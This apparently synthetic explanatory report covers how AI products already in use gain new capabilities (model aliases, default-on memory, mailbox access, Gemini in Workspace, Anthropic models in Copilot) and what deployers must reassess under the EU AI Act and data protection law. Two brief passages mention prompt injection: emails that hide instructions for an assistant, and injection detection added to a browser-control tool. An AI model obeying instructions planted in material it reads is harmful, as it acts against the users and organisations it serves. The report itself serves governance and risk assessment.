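# New capabilities in AI models already in use: what deployers must reassess, disclose and reclassify

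## What is a capability expansion, and who is responsible for a model in use?

A capability expansion is a change to an AI system already in use that lets the system do something it could not do, or was not permitted to do, when the organisation using it assessed it. The supplier usually makes the change, but the customer keeps many of the duties that depend on knowing about it.

A hypothetical company of a few hundred people licenses a text assistant in the spring. Staff type a question or paste in a document, the assistant answers, and nothing carries over into the next conversation. On that basis, the data protection officer writes a risk assessment, HR circulates a note on what the tool does, and a lawyer records that it falls outside the strictest parts of EU law. In the autumn, an employee gets an answer that draws on something she typed in July, and a colleague finds that the assistant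 can search his mailbox on request. Nobody at the company chose either function. The product's name and price haven't changed, and quite possibly the model hasn't either.

### Models, systems and the companies around them

Much official writing uses "model" and "system" interchangeably. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of both. They found the definitions confused, and trace much of the confusion to texts by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose wording many regulators borrowed. They propose definitions that are easier to apply. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including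 an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs. On this view the capacity to act belongs to the system, because a model cannot open a mailbox, for example, until somebody connects it to one.

The boundary between a model and the application built on it can determine who is held responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components they had built around the model had led it to generate the material.

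The main EU law is the AI Act, which assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces its definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a general-purpose system is a product built on such a model that can itself serve many purposes. The staff assistant is a general-purpose system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that EU lawmakers left these definitions unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

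By definition, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, an organisation has authority over a system when it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. Technical control is not necessary, so a company that could neither foresee nor stop an update is still the deployer of the updated product. Employees acting on its instructions are not separate deployers.

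How much a deployer can see and control depends on the kind of licence it holds. With API access, the deployer's own software sends requests to the provider's model, and the deployer builds most of the surrounding system. With a subscription, the deployer gets a finished assistant that the provider runs, along with some administrator settings. The third arrangement is AI embedded in other software, such as an HR package or an office suite. The vendor of that software may license the model from another firm, so a change can come from a supplier with which the deployer has no contract.

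A company can easily be both a provider and a deployer. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that an employer who gives staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the provider of that model and need not verify its compliance. This applies to the text assistant. But if the same company's IT team uses API access to build a helpdesk chatbot and launches it under the company's name, the company becomes the provider of the chatbot, and also its deployer if its own staff run it. When the model's supplier changes something, the company needs information from the supplier about the assistant and may owe others information about the chatbot.

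Using a system for a new purpose can also change a company's role. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has made any technical changes to the licensed product. Companies much less often become providers by modifying the model itself. The European Commission treats a customer who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the extra training used more than a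 third of the computing power of the original training.

### Three things that can change

A supplier can change the model, the system around it, or the safeguards and permissions that limit what both may do. CERRE draws a similar division for high-risk systems, and it also works for ordinary products. Changes to the model include further training and new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as images or voice). Changes to the system include adding tools (outside functions the model can call), connecting new data sources, building in software that lets the model work through several steps as an agent, and rewriting the standing instructions sent to the model with every request. Safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs and the thresholds at which those filters block something.

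Both changes that surprised the company in the autumn came from the system layer. Memory stores past conversations, and the software feeds extracts from them back to the model. Mailbox search is a tool with a permission attached. A compliance officer who watched only for new model names would have missed both changes.

The European Commission counts every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever name the provider sells it under. It chose this rule for legal certainty, because it found no good way to define which modifications are big enough to matter. A release with a new name and noticeably different abilities can therefore legally be the same model that the deployer already had. The rule settles the provider's obligations, but it gives a deployer no reason to assume that two versions behave alike.

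Permissions need separate attention because the deployer often controls some of them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers a hypothetical AI system with access to an email inbox and leaves the deployer to weigh the risks and benefits of what the system can access and what it may do there. The deployer should reassess these when a more capable system replaces the old one, or when people start to use the inbox for more confidential information. The second change is not strictly a capability expansion, because the software stays the same, but it makes an assessment outdated just as quickly, and no supplier will notify the deployer about it.

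### New abilities and changed behaviour

An update can also change how, or how well, the system performs its existing functions without adding or removing any. It might make answers longer, refusals rarer or summaries more accurate. As a rough test, an update is a capability expansion if it lets the system do a kind of task that it could not do, or was not permitted to do, on the day of the assessment. By this test, the mailbox search in the example is a capability expansion, but a better summary is not.

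The distinction between better quality and a new capability is not always clear. An assistant that translated Finnish badly in the spring and well in the autumn has gained no function, but staff who never trusted it with a Finnish contract may now do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that a modest-looking improvement on a general benchmark can become consequential in a particular operational setting. It is sensible to treat a gain in quality as a capability expansion once it changes what people use the system for.

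Changed behaviour can also cause harm. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, study cases where the same input gives a different output after an update and the user cannot tell why. Users learn when to trust a system and where it tends to fail, but that knowledge applies to the version they learned it on. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier recalibrates the scoring system, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The ward alarms may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed them, because nobody validated them on the new range of scores. Both papers describe how such problems can arise, but neither measures how often they do.

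When a model's behaviour changes, the deployer mostly needs to recheck test results. A new ability can require rechecking the original assessment, because it can bring in data, people and uses that the assessment did not cover.

### How silent is a silent change?

Suppliers rarely conceal a new feature, since they want customers to use it. Whether the news reaches the right person in time is another matter, and "silent" is best understood as a matter of degree. The mailbox search could have arrived in any of four ways:

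1. No notice. The supplier turns the function on and the company hears about it from its staff, or does not hear.
2. A line in a change log. The fact is public, on a page that nobody at the company has the job of reading.
3. An administrator notice, with the feature on by default. A named person receives a message and can switch the function off, but if she is on leave it goes live.
4. Opt-in. Nothing happens until the customer agrees.

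A change is silent when the deployer gets no notice specific and early enough to assess it before it takes effect. The first way is always silent and the second nearly always. Opt-in is not silent if the company controls the setting, but if each employee can accept the new function, the organisation may know no more than it would from a change log. An administrator notice can still leave a change silent if it is too vague or too late. A message sent a month ahead that describes the change only as "richer context from your work" gives the deployer almost nothing to assess, and an exact description sent on the morning of the launch comes too late for an assessment that takes two weeks.

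Ferrario and Hatherley list three ways information about an update fails to reach users, so sending a notice does not necessarily inform them. The information may not exist in usable form because nobody logged or documented the change. It may exist but be kept in technical documentation or another department, or be unavailable when the user has to make a decision. Or the user may have it but find it too detailed, abstract or technical to act on. Ferrario and Hatherley also note that copies of the same system can behave differently at different sites because update schedules differ, so one employee can have mailbox search while a colleague at the next desk does not.

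They propose a threshold for disclosure: suppliers would announce only changes that affect how far a given group of users should rely on the system, because a stream of trivial notices would overload users and bury the important ones. This argument is persuasive for small shifts in behaviour, but much less so for new abilities. A notice such as "the assistant can now read your email" is one sentence long, and hardly anyone would consider it trivial.

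### What a change makes out of date

A deployer's first review of an AI product normally produces a risk assessment, a disclosure to users and a legal classification, all of which describe the product as it was at that time.

The company's risk assessment in the example may include the data protection impact assessment that EU law requires for some processing of personal data. It assumed that text disappeared when a conversation ended, but text now persists. The mailboxes hold messages from customers and job applicants who have never heard of the assistant, and an outsider can send an email containing instructions that the assistant might follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes earlier findings as "incomplete" once a deployment acquires new tools. Here, what the company learned in the spring about the accuracy of the answers may still hold, but the assessment does not cover the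 most important risks, which come from the stored text and the mailboxes.

The disclosure is a more serious problem. If HR told staff that the assistant sees only what they paste into it, that statement became false the day the mailbox function went live, and staff still rely on it when they type.

The legal classification depends on the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. A provider can therefore change a system's classification by rewriting its product page, which providers tend to do when they add features. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes to treat a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude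 those uses. The text is a consultation draft and would not be binding even when final.

The Act sorts systems into four tiers. The top tier is prohibited practices, of which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including emotion recognition in workplaces. The second tier, high-risk systems, covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, and AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate under Annex I, such as medical devices. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, and the fourth covers everything else, for which the Act sets no requirements by tier. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October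 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, transparency duties now apply from 2 August 2026, Annex III high-risk rules from 2 December 2027, and high-risk rules for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The newest prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Compliance files from before July 2026 probably still carry the old high-risk dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

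The tier makes a large practical difference for the company with the text assistant. The European Commission says, "In principle, the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications." The exception is the high-risk tier, where a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's answer covers only the AI Act, and a change can trigger separate obligations under data protection law. The company can also rely on that answer only if its product is still in the tier the lawyer assigned in the spring, when the assistant could not read anyone's mail.

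## How do new capabilities reach existing customers, and how often?

New capabilities reach existing customers by five main routes. An existing model name can start pointing to a newer model. A supplier can switch on a feature for every customer of a cloud product, or offer a new tool within the existing licence. An outside tool that the model already calls can change, and a software vendor can start running its product on another company's model. Customers' chances of noticing and refusing a change vary greatly by route.

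### A name that leads to a newer model

Software that uses a model through an API includes the model's name in every request, which the provider's servers use to select the model to run. Some names identify a snapshot, which is a fixed and usually dated version. Others are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer version without any change to the customer's code. Always calling a snapshot is called version pinning.

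Google tells developers that its "latest" aliases will switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. The Gemini API change log shows `gemini-flash-latest` moving to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Other providers also redirect aliases, but with less obvious names. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` had pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months.

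A provider can change the model behind a name even if it describes that name as stable. Google recommends "stable" names for most finished applications, says that stable models "usually don't change", and gives `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example. On 8 October 2026, it began routing requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the same day, it began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change log contains no earlier warning of either change, though Google may have emailed the customers affected. On Google Cloud, which sells the same family of models, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, which is less convenient for customers but makes the change obvious.

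Microsoft lets customers choose among three settings for standard deployments in Foundry, its cloud service for AI models: upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only when the current version retires, or never upgrade automatically. It gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default, and customers can look up which version they are running. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working on the retirement date. Requests to retired Anthropic and OpenAI models also fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page.

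| Service | Notice before a finished model retires | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | They fail, though some customers can arrange dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | They fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days by email; the date is normally fixed at launch, 18 months ahead | Standard deployments move to the replacement unless the customer opted out |
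| Google Cloud | Google announces a date once the next stable version is out | They typically fail |

Preview models get much less notice, sometimes only two weeks. The published notice periods also have exceptions. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API on 14 January 2027, giving customers three months' notice instead of six. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement.

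An automatic upgrade can change a deployed model substantially. When two versions of GPT-4o were retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. Standard deployments are tied to one region, and GPT-5.1 had not previously been available on them, so customers who wanted to test it first had to use another deployment type. That may be a problem for a company that chose regional processing to keep personal data in one place.

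Customers on an alias often cannot tell which model they have. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they examined offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer whose settings had not changed since April reports less consistent scores for short audio clips and asks whether Google can swap the model without changing its name. The question was reasonable, because in March Google had pointed the name of the previous preview, `gemini-3-pro-preview`, at its successor.

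Redirecting a model name to a different model usually changes behaviour more than it adds functions. The helpdesk chatbot in the earlier example still takes in and returns text whichever model runs behind it, because the company's own software controls which tools the model can call.

### A feature switched on for everyone

A finished assistant gives the customer less protection. Suppliers of cloud software typically run one product for all customers and give each a separate area, called a tenant, with its own users and settings. The supplier releases a feature by changing a default centrally, and the feature then appears in the tenants, often in stages. Staff may see it before the compliance officer does. An administrator can refuse it only if the supplier has provided a setting to turn it off, and the customer usually can't go back to an old version of the whole product.

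The models inside these assistants change quickly too. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API. According to OpenAI's help page, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers configure for a particular task. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API could keep it until January 2027, so how long a company could keep the model depended on its licence.

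Abraham and Bucknall's sample includes seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot of the model the chatbot uses. 9to5Google (2025) reported that when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, the Gemini app did not indicate the change.

### A new tool or data connection

Suppliers sometimes add a tool to a model without changing the model itself. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and five weeks later added a preview of Computer Use, a tool for operating browsers, phones and desktop computers, without changing the model's name. The release included detection of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. A deployer assessing a text-only chatbot would have had little reason to consider an attack on the chatbot's control of a browser.

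With API access, the customer can easily refuse such a tool, because its own developers have to add the tool to their requests. Otherwise, the application works as before for as long as the model is available. The problem for the compliance officer is that one of the company's own developers can add the tool in an afternoon, under a licence the company approved long ago.

If an organisation's administrator has allowed a subscription product to connect to outside services in general, staff may be able to use each new connection as soon as the supplier adds it. The organisation could refuse the connection, but only if somebody notices that it has been added.

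### An outside tool that changes

A model can also gain capabilities when someone changes a tool it already uses. Suppose a company's assistant calls a mailbox search run by the company's office software vendor, and the vendor extends the search to calendars and shared drives. The same function call now returns more data. The model's provider may not know about the change. The deployer can learn of it from the vendor's release notes, but can keep the old behaviour only if the vendor maintains separate versions.

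This also makes the deployer's own records less reliable for judging risk. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on estimating the risk of a planned change from an agent's logs, assumes that the rest of the deployment stays the same. If a tool, the software that runs the model, or the model served under a fixed name changes without notice, the logged steps no longer represent how the agent behaves. Six months of trouble-free logs from the mailbox search would therefore be little evidence that the search is safe now that it covers the shared drives.

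Tools that come with an agent can change on short notice as well. On 17 September 2026 Google released a new version of its Antigravity Agent, which writes code and manages files on Google's servers. The new version searched files and code with dedicated functions instead of general commands, and it edited files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Google shut the old version down on 5 October, eighteen days later. Customers who read only the agent's final answers only had to change the version name. Those who ran the tools on their own machines had to adapt their software, which gave them a reason to look at what was new.

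### Another company's model underneath

The chains are longest when a vendor builds a product on another company's model. Box (2026), which sells online document storage, listed Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash among the models in its product in September 2026. A month later, Google started sending Gemini API requests for that model to its successor. Whether Box's customers got the newer model depends on which Google service Box uses, and most of those customers would have had no reason to ask.

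Notice of a model's retirement tends to reach the vendor but not the vendor's customers. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, and tells those on cloud platforms to check the platform's retirement dates instead of relying on an email. The vendor then decides what to tell its own customers. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that workflows using two Claude models would fail after that date, and told them to choose replacements. The notice was effective, partly because the consequence of ignoring it was obvious. If a vendor picks the replacement itself, its customers are spared that work, but nothing alerts them that the model has changed.

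A hosting platform can withdraw a model earlier or later than its developer does. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the withdrawal of Claude Opus 4 from the company's data platform for 1 May, six weeks before Anthropic's own date. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after its retirement from Anthropic's API. Safeguards can also differ between hosts. Azure applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a vendor can change what its product blocks just by changing host.

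Ordinary change control misses much of this. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release is not a change event inside the customer's institution. Nobody at the customer files a change request or approves the release.

### How often updates add something

The most direct count comes from The Future Society, an organisation that works on AI governance, in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. Its researchers analysed 143 change logs, each recording an update, that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. They sorted the updates into eight types and mapped each type to the sources of systemic risk in the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Systemic risk here means, roughly, large-scale harm from widely used and highly capable models. The kinds of update they describe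 include:

- expanded capabilities, such as longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- new features, such as web search in Mistral's assistant, Le Chat
- new platforms, such as the Gemini app on iPhones
- minor performance improvements
- updates to developer tools
- safety improvements.

They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capability or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused mainly on safety and security. Updated models were also, on average, 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their initial release. These gains reflect every change made to a model after its first release, so they don't measure the effect of a typical update.

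The 61.1% measures potential for risk, which the researchers assigned by type of update. They did not count actual harms. The organisation that coded the updates also argues for more oversight of them. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 143 updates, so the researchers may have counted some updates under more than one type. The figure also doesn't measure capability expansion as a deployer would understand it. Releasing an app on iPhones widens its reach across society but adds little for a company that already uses it on laptops. Access to mailboxes could matter a great deal to an employer while barely affecting systemic risk.

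Change logs also leave out some changes, sometimes because the provider has not yet discovered them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts how three bugs degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 without any change to the API. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests.

More recent evidence suggests that the pace has not slowed. Google's log for the Gemini API has 56 dated entries between 8 January and 13 October 2026, or about one every five days. By a rough count, a dozen record a new function for an existing model or tool, or an existing model name being moved to a different model. Most of the others concern new models, retirements and billing. Anyone relying on the log to catch capability expansions would have had to read all 56.

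Other providers' logs may be less useful. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers they studied keep public release notes, which cover launches and prices fairly thoroughly. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two flag changes relevant to safety. The providers averaged 44% of the available points, with OpenAI and Cohere at about 62% and Meta at 22%. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Providers may leave changes out partly because they don't fully know what has changed. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, said that training is often "more discovery than invention" and that a shallow account of the differences could give false confidence. That reason doesn't apply to a new tool, which somebody has to build deliberately.

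*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for changes directly instead of counting announcements. It monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. It detected 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their parameters. The researchers asked some of the providers for confirmation. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method detects shifts in a model's outputs but doesn't show whether the model can do anything new, so the results are better evidence of silent changes than of capability expansions.

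### Why suppliers update everyone, and what it costs to stay put

Suppliers have good reasons not to let each customer choose its own version indefinitely. Old models take up computing capacity, and Anthropic says it retires them to make room for new ones. Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, also to preserve capacity. OpenAI gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons for a round of retirements, according to an email that a customer copied into *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's forum. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the company said this would let it concentrate on the models most people use.

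Security is also a reason to keep all customers on one current version, because the supplier can fix a flaw for everybody at once instead of patching and testing twenty versions. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. But none of this explains why a new feature should be on by default, since a supplier can patch a flaw for every customer on the same day and still leave a feature such as mailbox access off until each customer agrees.

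A deployer that freezes its model version mostly postpones testing, and the old version may become less reliable and comparatively expensive in the meantime. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that deprecated models, those with a retirement date, were likely to be less reliable than active ones. The old version can also cost more to run than its replacement. Google, for example, launched Gemini 3.6 Flash at a lower price than Gemini 3.5 Flash. A customer who skips several versions still has to assess a larger change at the end, by a date that the supplier sets. Microsoft grants no extensions, and customers who reserve capacity in a particular region have only about 30 days to test the replacement there before the old model retires.

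Customers can also misjudge what they have frozen. In *Clarification needed*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer using a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini asks whether the general name will still work after OpenAI retires the snapshot. OpenAI's schedule lists both for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

More seriously, pinning normally fixes only the model. The provider may still change the standing instructions, the filters or how requests are routed, and Abraham and Bucknall found no model provider that lets outsiders verify that the version being served is the one they evaluated. Microsoft promises that a finished model's parameters stay fixed and that security patches do not affect its outputs, but customers cannot verify this. A stronger guarantee is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models for others, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so customers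 who record the code can later confirm that the deployment is identical, bit for bit.

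## What happened when products gained memory, tools and new media?

The best-documented additions of 2025 and 2026 came through ready-made assistants and office software, where the supplier chooses the default settings. Administrators could usually opt out, but they often had only two to four weeks to do so. Google began giving customers on its Business plans the new functions on the day it announced them.

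| Addition | Start date for business customers | Default | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Google Workspace | 15 January 2025 on Business plans, 29 January on Enterprise plans | On | None on Business plans, two weeks on Enterprise plans |
| Memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 2025 | On | The setting appeared in spring 2025, before the feature |
| Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot | 7 January 2026 | On for most customers, off in most of Europe | 30 days |
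| Improved memory in ChatGPT Enterprise | 25 June 2026 | Off for about two weeks, then on | About two weeks |
| ChatGPT Work, an agent | 9 July 2026 | Off for two weeks, then on | Two weeks |
| New voice mode in ChatGPT | 23 July 2026 | Off for two weeks, then on wherever voice was already enabled | Two weeks |

### Memory

ChatGPT's memory, like that of the text assistant in the earlier example, is stored text that software feeds back to the model. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a product page last updated in June 2025, describes two kinds. Saved memories are short notes, such as how a user likes meeting minutes laid out, which ChatGPT can store at the user's request or unprompted. Saved memories reached the Team and Enterprise editions in September 2024. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI added chat history, which lets ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations.

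Saved memories are fairly easy to supervise because ChatGPT displays a message when it stores one and keeps them in a list. Chat history, which lets ChatGPT draw on old conversations, is harder to supervise. Users had little reason to expect ChatGPT to use those conversations again, and only those who had already switched memory off were exempt by default.

Individual subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans got the extension first, and OpenAI promised it to business and education customers "in a few weeks". It is hard to establish when those customers got it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* have no entry for it in 2025, though an August 2025 entry about a study mode mentions in passing that ChatGPT can personalise answers "based on your past chats if memory is on". On 25 June 2026, OpenAI announced improved memory for the same customers, saying it would use past chats instead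 of "relying only on details saved manually". From these notes, a compliance officer could date the change to spring 2025, August 2025 or summer 2026.

OpenAI announced the 2026 release much more clearly. Improved memory stayed off for about two weeks unless an Enterprise administrator enabled it, then came on in eligible workspaces unless the administrator opted out. Administrators and users can both switch back to saved memories only, and users can see which past chats influenced an answer. If nobody changed the settings, an assessment that described memory as a list of saved notes became wrong after those two weeks.

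OpenAI is more cautious with health data and leaves improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work. Its business associate agreement, the contract US health law requires before a supplier handles patient data, does not cover the feature, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information while using it. Ordinary employers get the feature in their workspaces by default, even though their HR departments also handle sickness records.

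Microsoft's *MC1057711*, a notice to administrators from spring 2025, introduced a control called Enhanced Personalization. The control was already on, but the features it governed were due over the following months. An administrator who opened the control that April could learn that it concerned the processing of communications data, but had no features to assess yet.

Saved memories followed in July. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025) explained that an administrator with a suitable role could turn them off for a whole organisation by changing the control through Microsoft's programming interface. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that Copilot would also use chat history. After revisions to the timetable, Microsoft's *MC1158329* (2025) put the general release in mid-September 2026 and left existing administrator settings unchanged. The extension would therefore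 apply by default to any company that had left the control on in 2025.

The same control covers communication memory, which summarises emails, chats and meeting transcripts. Communication memory is on by default for licensed users, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*. It is a much bigger change than remembering an employee's preferred format, because the summaries can include information about colleagues and customers who have never used Copilot.

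### What stored memory does to retention and access requests

Many companies delete chats after a fixed period and record that period in their risk assessment, but memory can make that record false. In May 2026, while Copilot memory was still in preview, Microsoft told administrators that their retention policies did not apply to it. If a company deletes Copilot chats after three months, anything Copilot saved to memory from them remains until the employee deletes it separately. OpenAI similarly warned in 2024 that deleting a ChatGPT chat does not delete the memories made from it.

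Turning memory off does not necessarily erase it. With memory off, Microsoft Copilot stops using saved memories but keeps them. After 30 days, it deletes details inferred from chat history. If memory stays on and a user deletes every chat that mentioned a fact, Copilot deletes the inferred version within seven days. A data protection officer documenting how long the company keeps this information therefore needs at least three different answers.

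Access requests get harder for similar reasons. Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Copilot's memories sit in a hidden folder of each user's mailbox, in the same technical category as the user's contacts, so an administrator has to know to look there. Administrators can search for and export saved and inferred memories, but not the instructions that users write for Copilot, which each user has to export by hand. Microsoft's audit log does not record memory actions, so if a memory about a job applicant turns out to be wrong, the company may not be able to tell when Copilot stored it.

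The person making the request does not have to be a user. A manager who spends a month asking Copilot for advice about a difficult subordinate may leave a description of that subordinate in her mailbox. The subordinate can request it, but the company would probably not think to search there.

Memory can also carry information from one context into another. Suppose an HR manager plans redundancies with the assistant in the morning, then shares her screen in the afternoon while it helps draft the staff newsletter. If the assistant mentions "the upcoming restructuring", that would be a serious leak, even though it used only her own data. Lawyers and consultants who work for competing clients face the same problem. Since August 2025, OpenAI has offered a partial remedy. Users can give a project its own memory, so that no remembered information passes into or out of it, but they have to choose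 this option when they create the project. Administrators of Microsoft Copilot cannot restrict what kinds of information it remembers.

Neither OpenAI's release notes nor Microsoft's guidance gives a figure for how often memories appear in the wrong conversation, so deployers cannot estimate the size of the risk from these documents. The mechanism is still clear enough to justify reassessment.

### Gemini arrives in the office suite

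Google Workspace is the office suite that includes Gmail, Docs and Meet. Until January 2025, business customers had to buy an add-on to use the Gemini assistant in those applications. On 15 January, Google (2025) announced that the Business and Enterprise plans would include Gemini, and started the rollout to Business customers the same day. Gemini could summarise email threads, answer questions about a user's inbox, search files in Drive and take notes in meetings. Google excluded education and nonprofit subscriptions, among others, from the change.

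Before the change, many assessments would have relied on the unstated assumption that a company without an AI licence had no AI in its office software. That was no longer true, because a company that had declined the add-on for privacy reasons now had Gemini anyway, probably with no risk assessment or staff guidance for it.

Google gave existing customers much more warning of the price increase than of the Gemini functions. It promised at least 30 days' notice by email and in the administrator's console before any price change. Customers with subscriptions for more than ten users paid more from 17 March 2025 at the earliest, two months after Gemini had begun to appear in their mailboxes.

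9to5Google's *Most Google Workspace admins can't disable Gemini without talking to support* reported that most administrators had to contact Google's support staff to turn Gemini off. Only certain Enterprise and education editions include the setting that turns it off in individual applications. Administrators of Business plans have some broader controls, including those for the separate Gemini app, meeting notes and Workspace's "smart features", which Gemini needs to work in the other applications.

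Even the finer setting is a poor way to keep Gemini away from a set of documents, because it controls where staff can open Gemini. Google explains that if an administrator turns Gemini off in Drive, a user can still open it in Gmail and ask about a Drive file. An administrator who turned Gemini off in Drive and recorded that it had no access to the company's files would have been wrong.

A feature's release from beta could also undo an administrator's earlier decision to turn it off. According to Google's *Turn Workspace apps in Gemini on or off (Beta)*, the connection between the Gemini app and users' Workspace data would be on by default when it left beta in late April 2025, replacing whatever the administrator had chosen during the beta. Administrators could set a new preference beforehand, but those who had already turned the connection off had to do so again to keep it off.

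### Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Within months, Microsoft changed Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot from opt-in to on by default for most commercial customers. According to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, when Claude was introduced in September 2025, customers had to opt in and accept separate terms from Anthropic. The new default setting appeared in the administrator's console on 8 December and took effect on 7 January 2026.

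At the same time, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, and brought Anthropic's models under its own contract terms. For many customers this was simpler and arguably safer than a separate agreement with Anthropic. But a customer's documents could now go to a firm that did not appear in the customer's assessment. The models served some of Copilot's most capable functions, including its Researcher agent and an agent mode in Excel. Administrators could refuse the models, but they would lose the features that depend on Claude.

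Microsoft left the setting off in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), such as Norway and Switzerland. The models were outside its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. European customers who had opted in under the old terms had to opt in again.

A few months later, European customers got a second setting with a different default. According to a copy of the notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint would use Anthropic's models from 4 May 2026, and the data would leave the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft describes this setting as separate from the January one. It is on by default for European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, while older customers have to look up their default in the messages Microsoft sent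 them. However, according to Microsoft's *MC1296489*, the option to choose Anthropic's models when editing Word documents is off by default in Europe.

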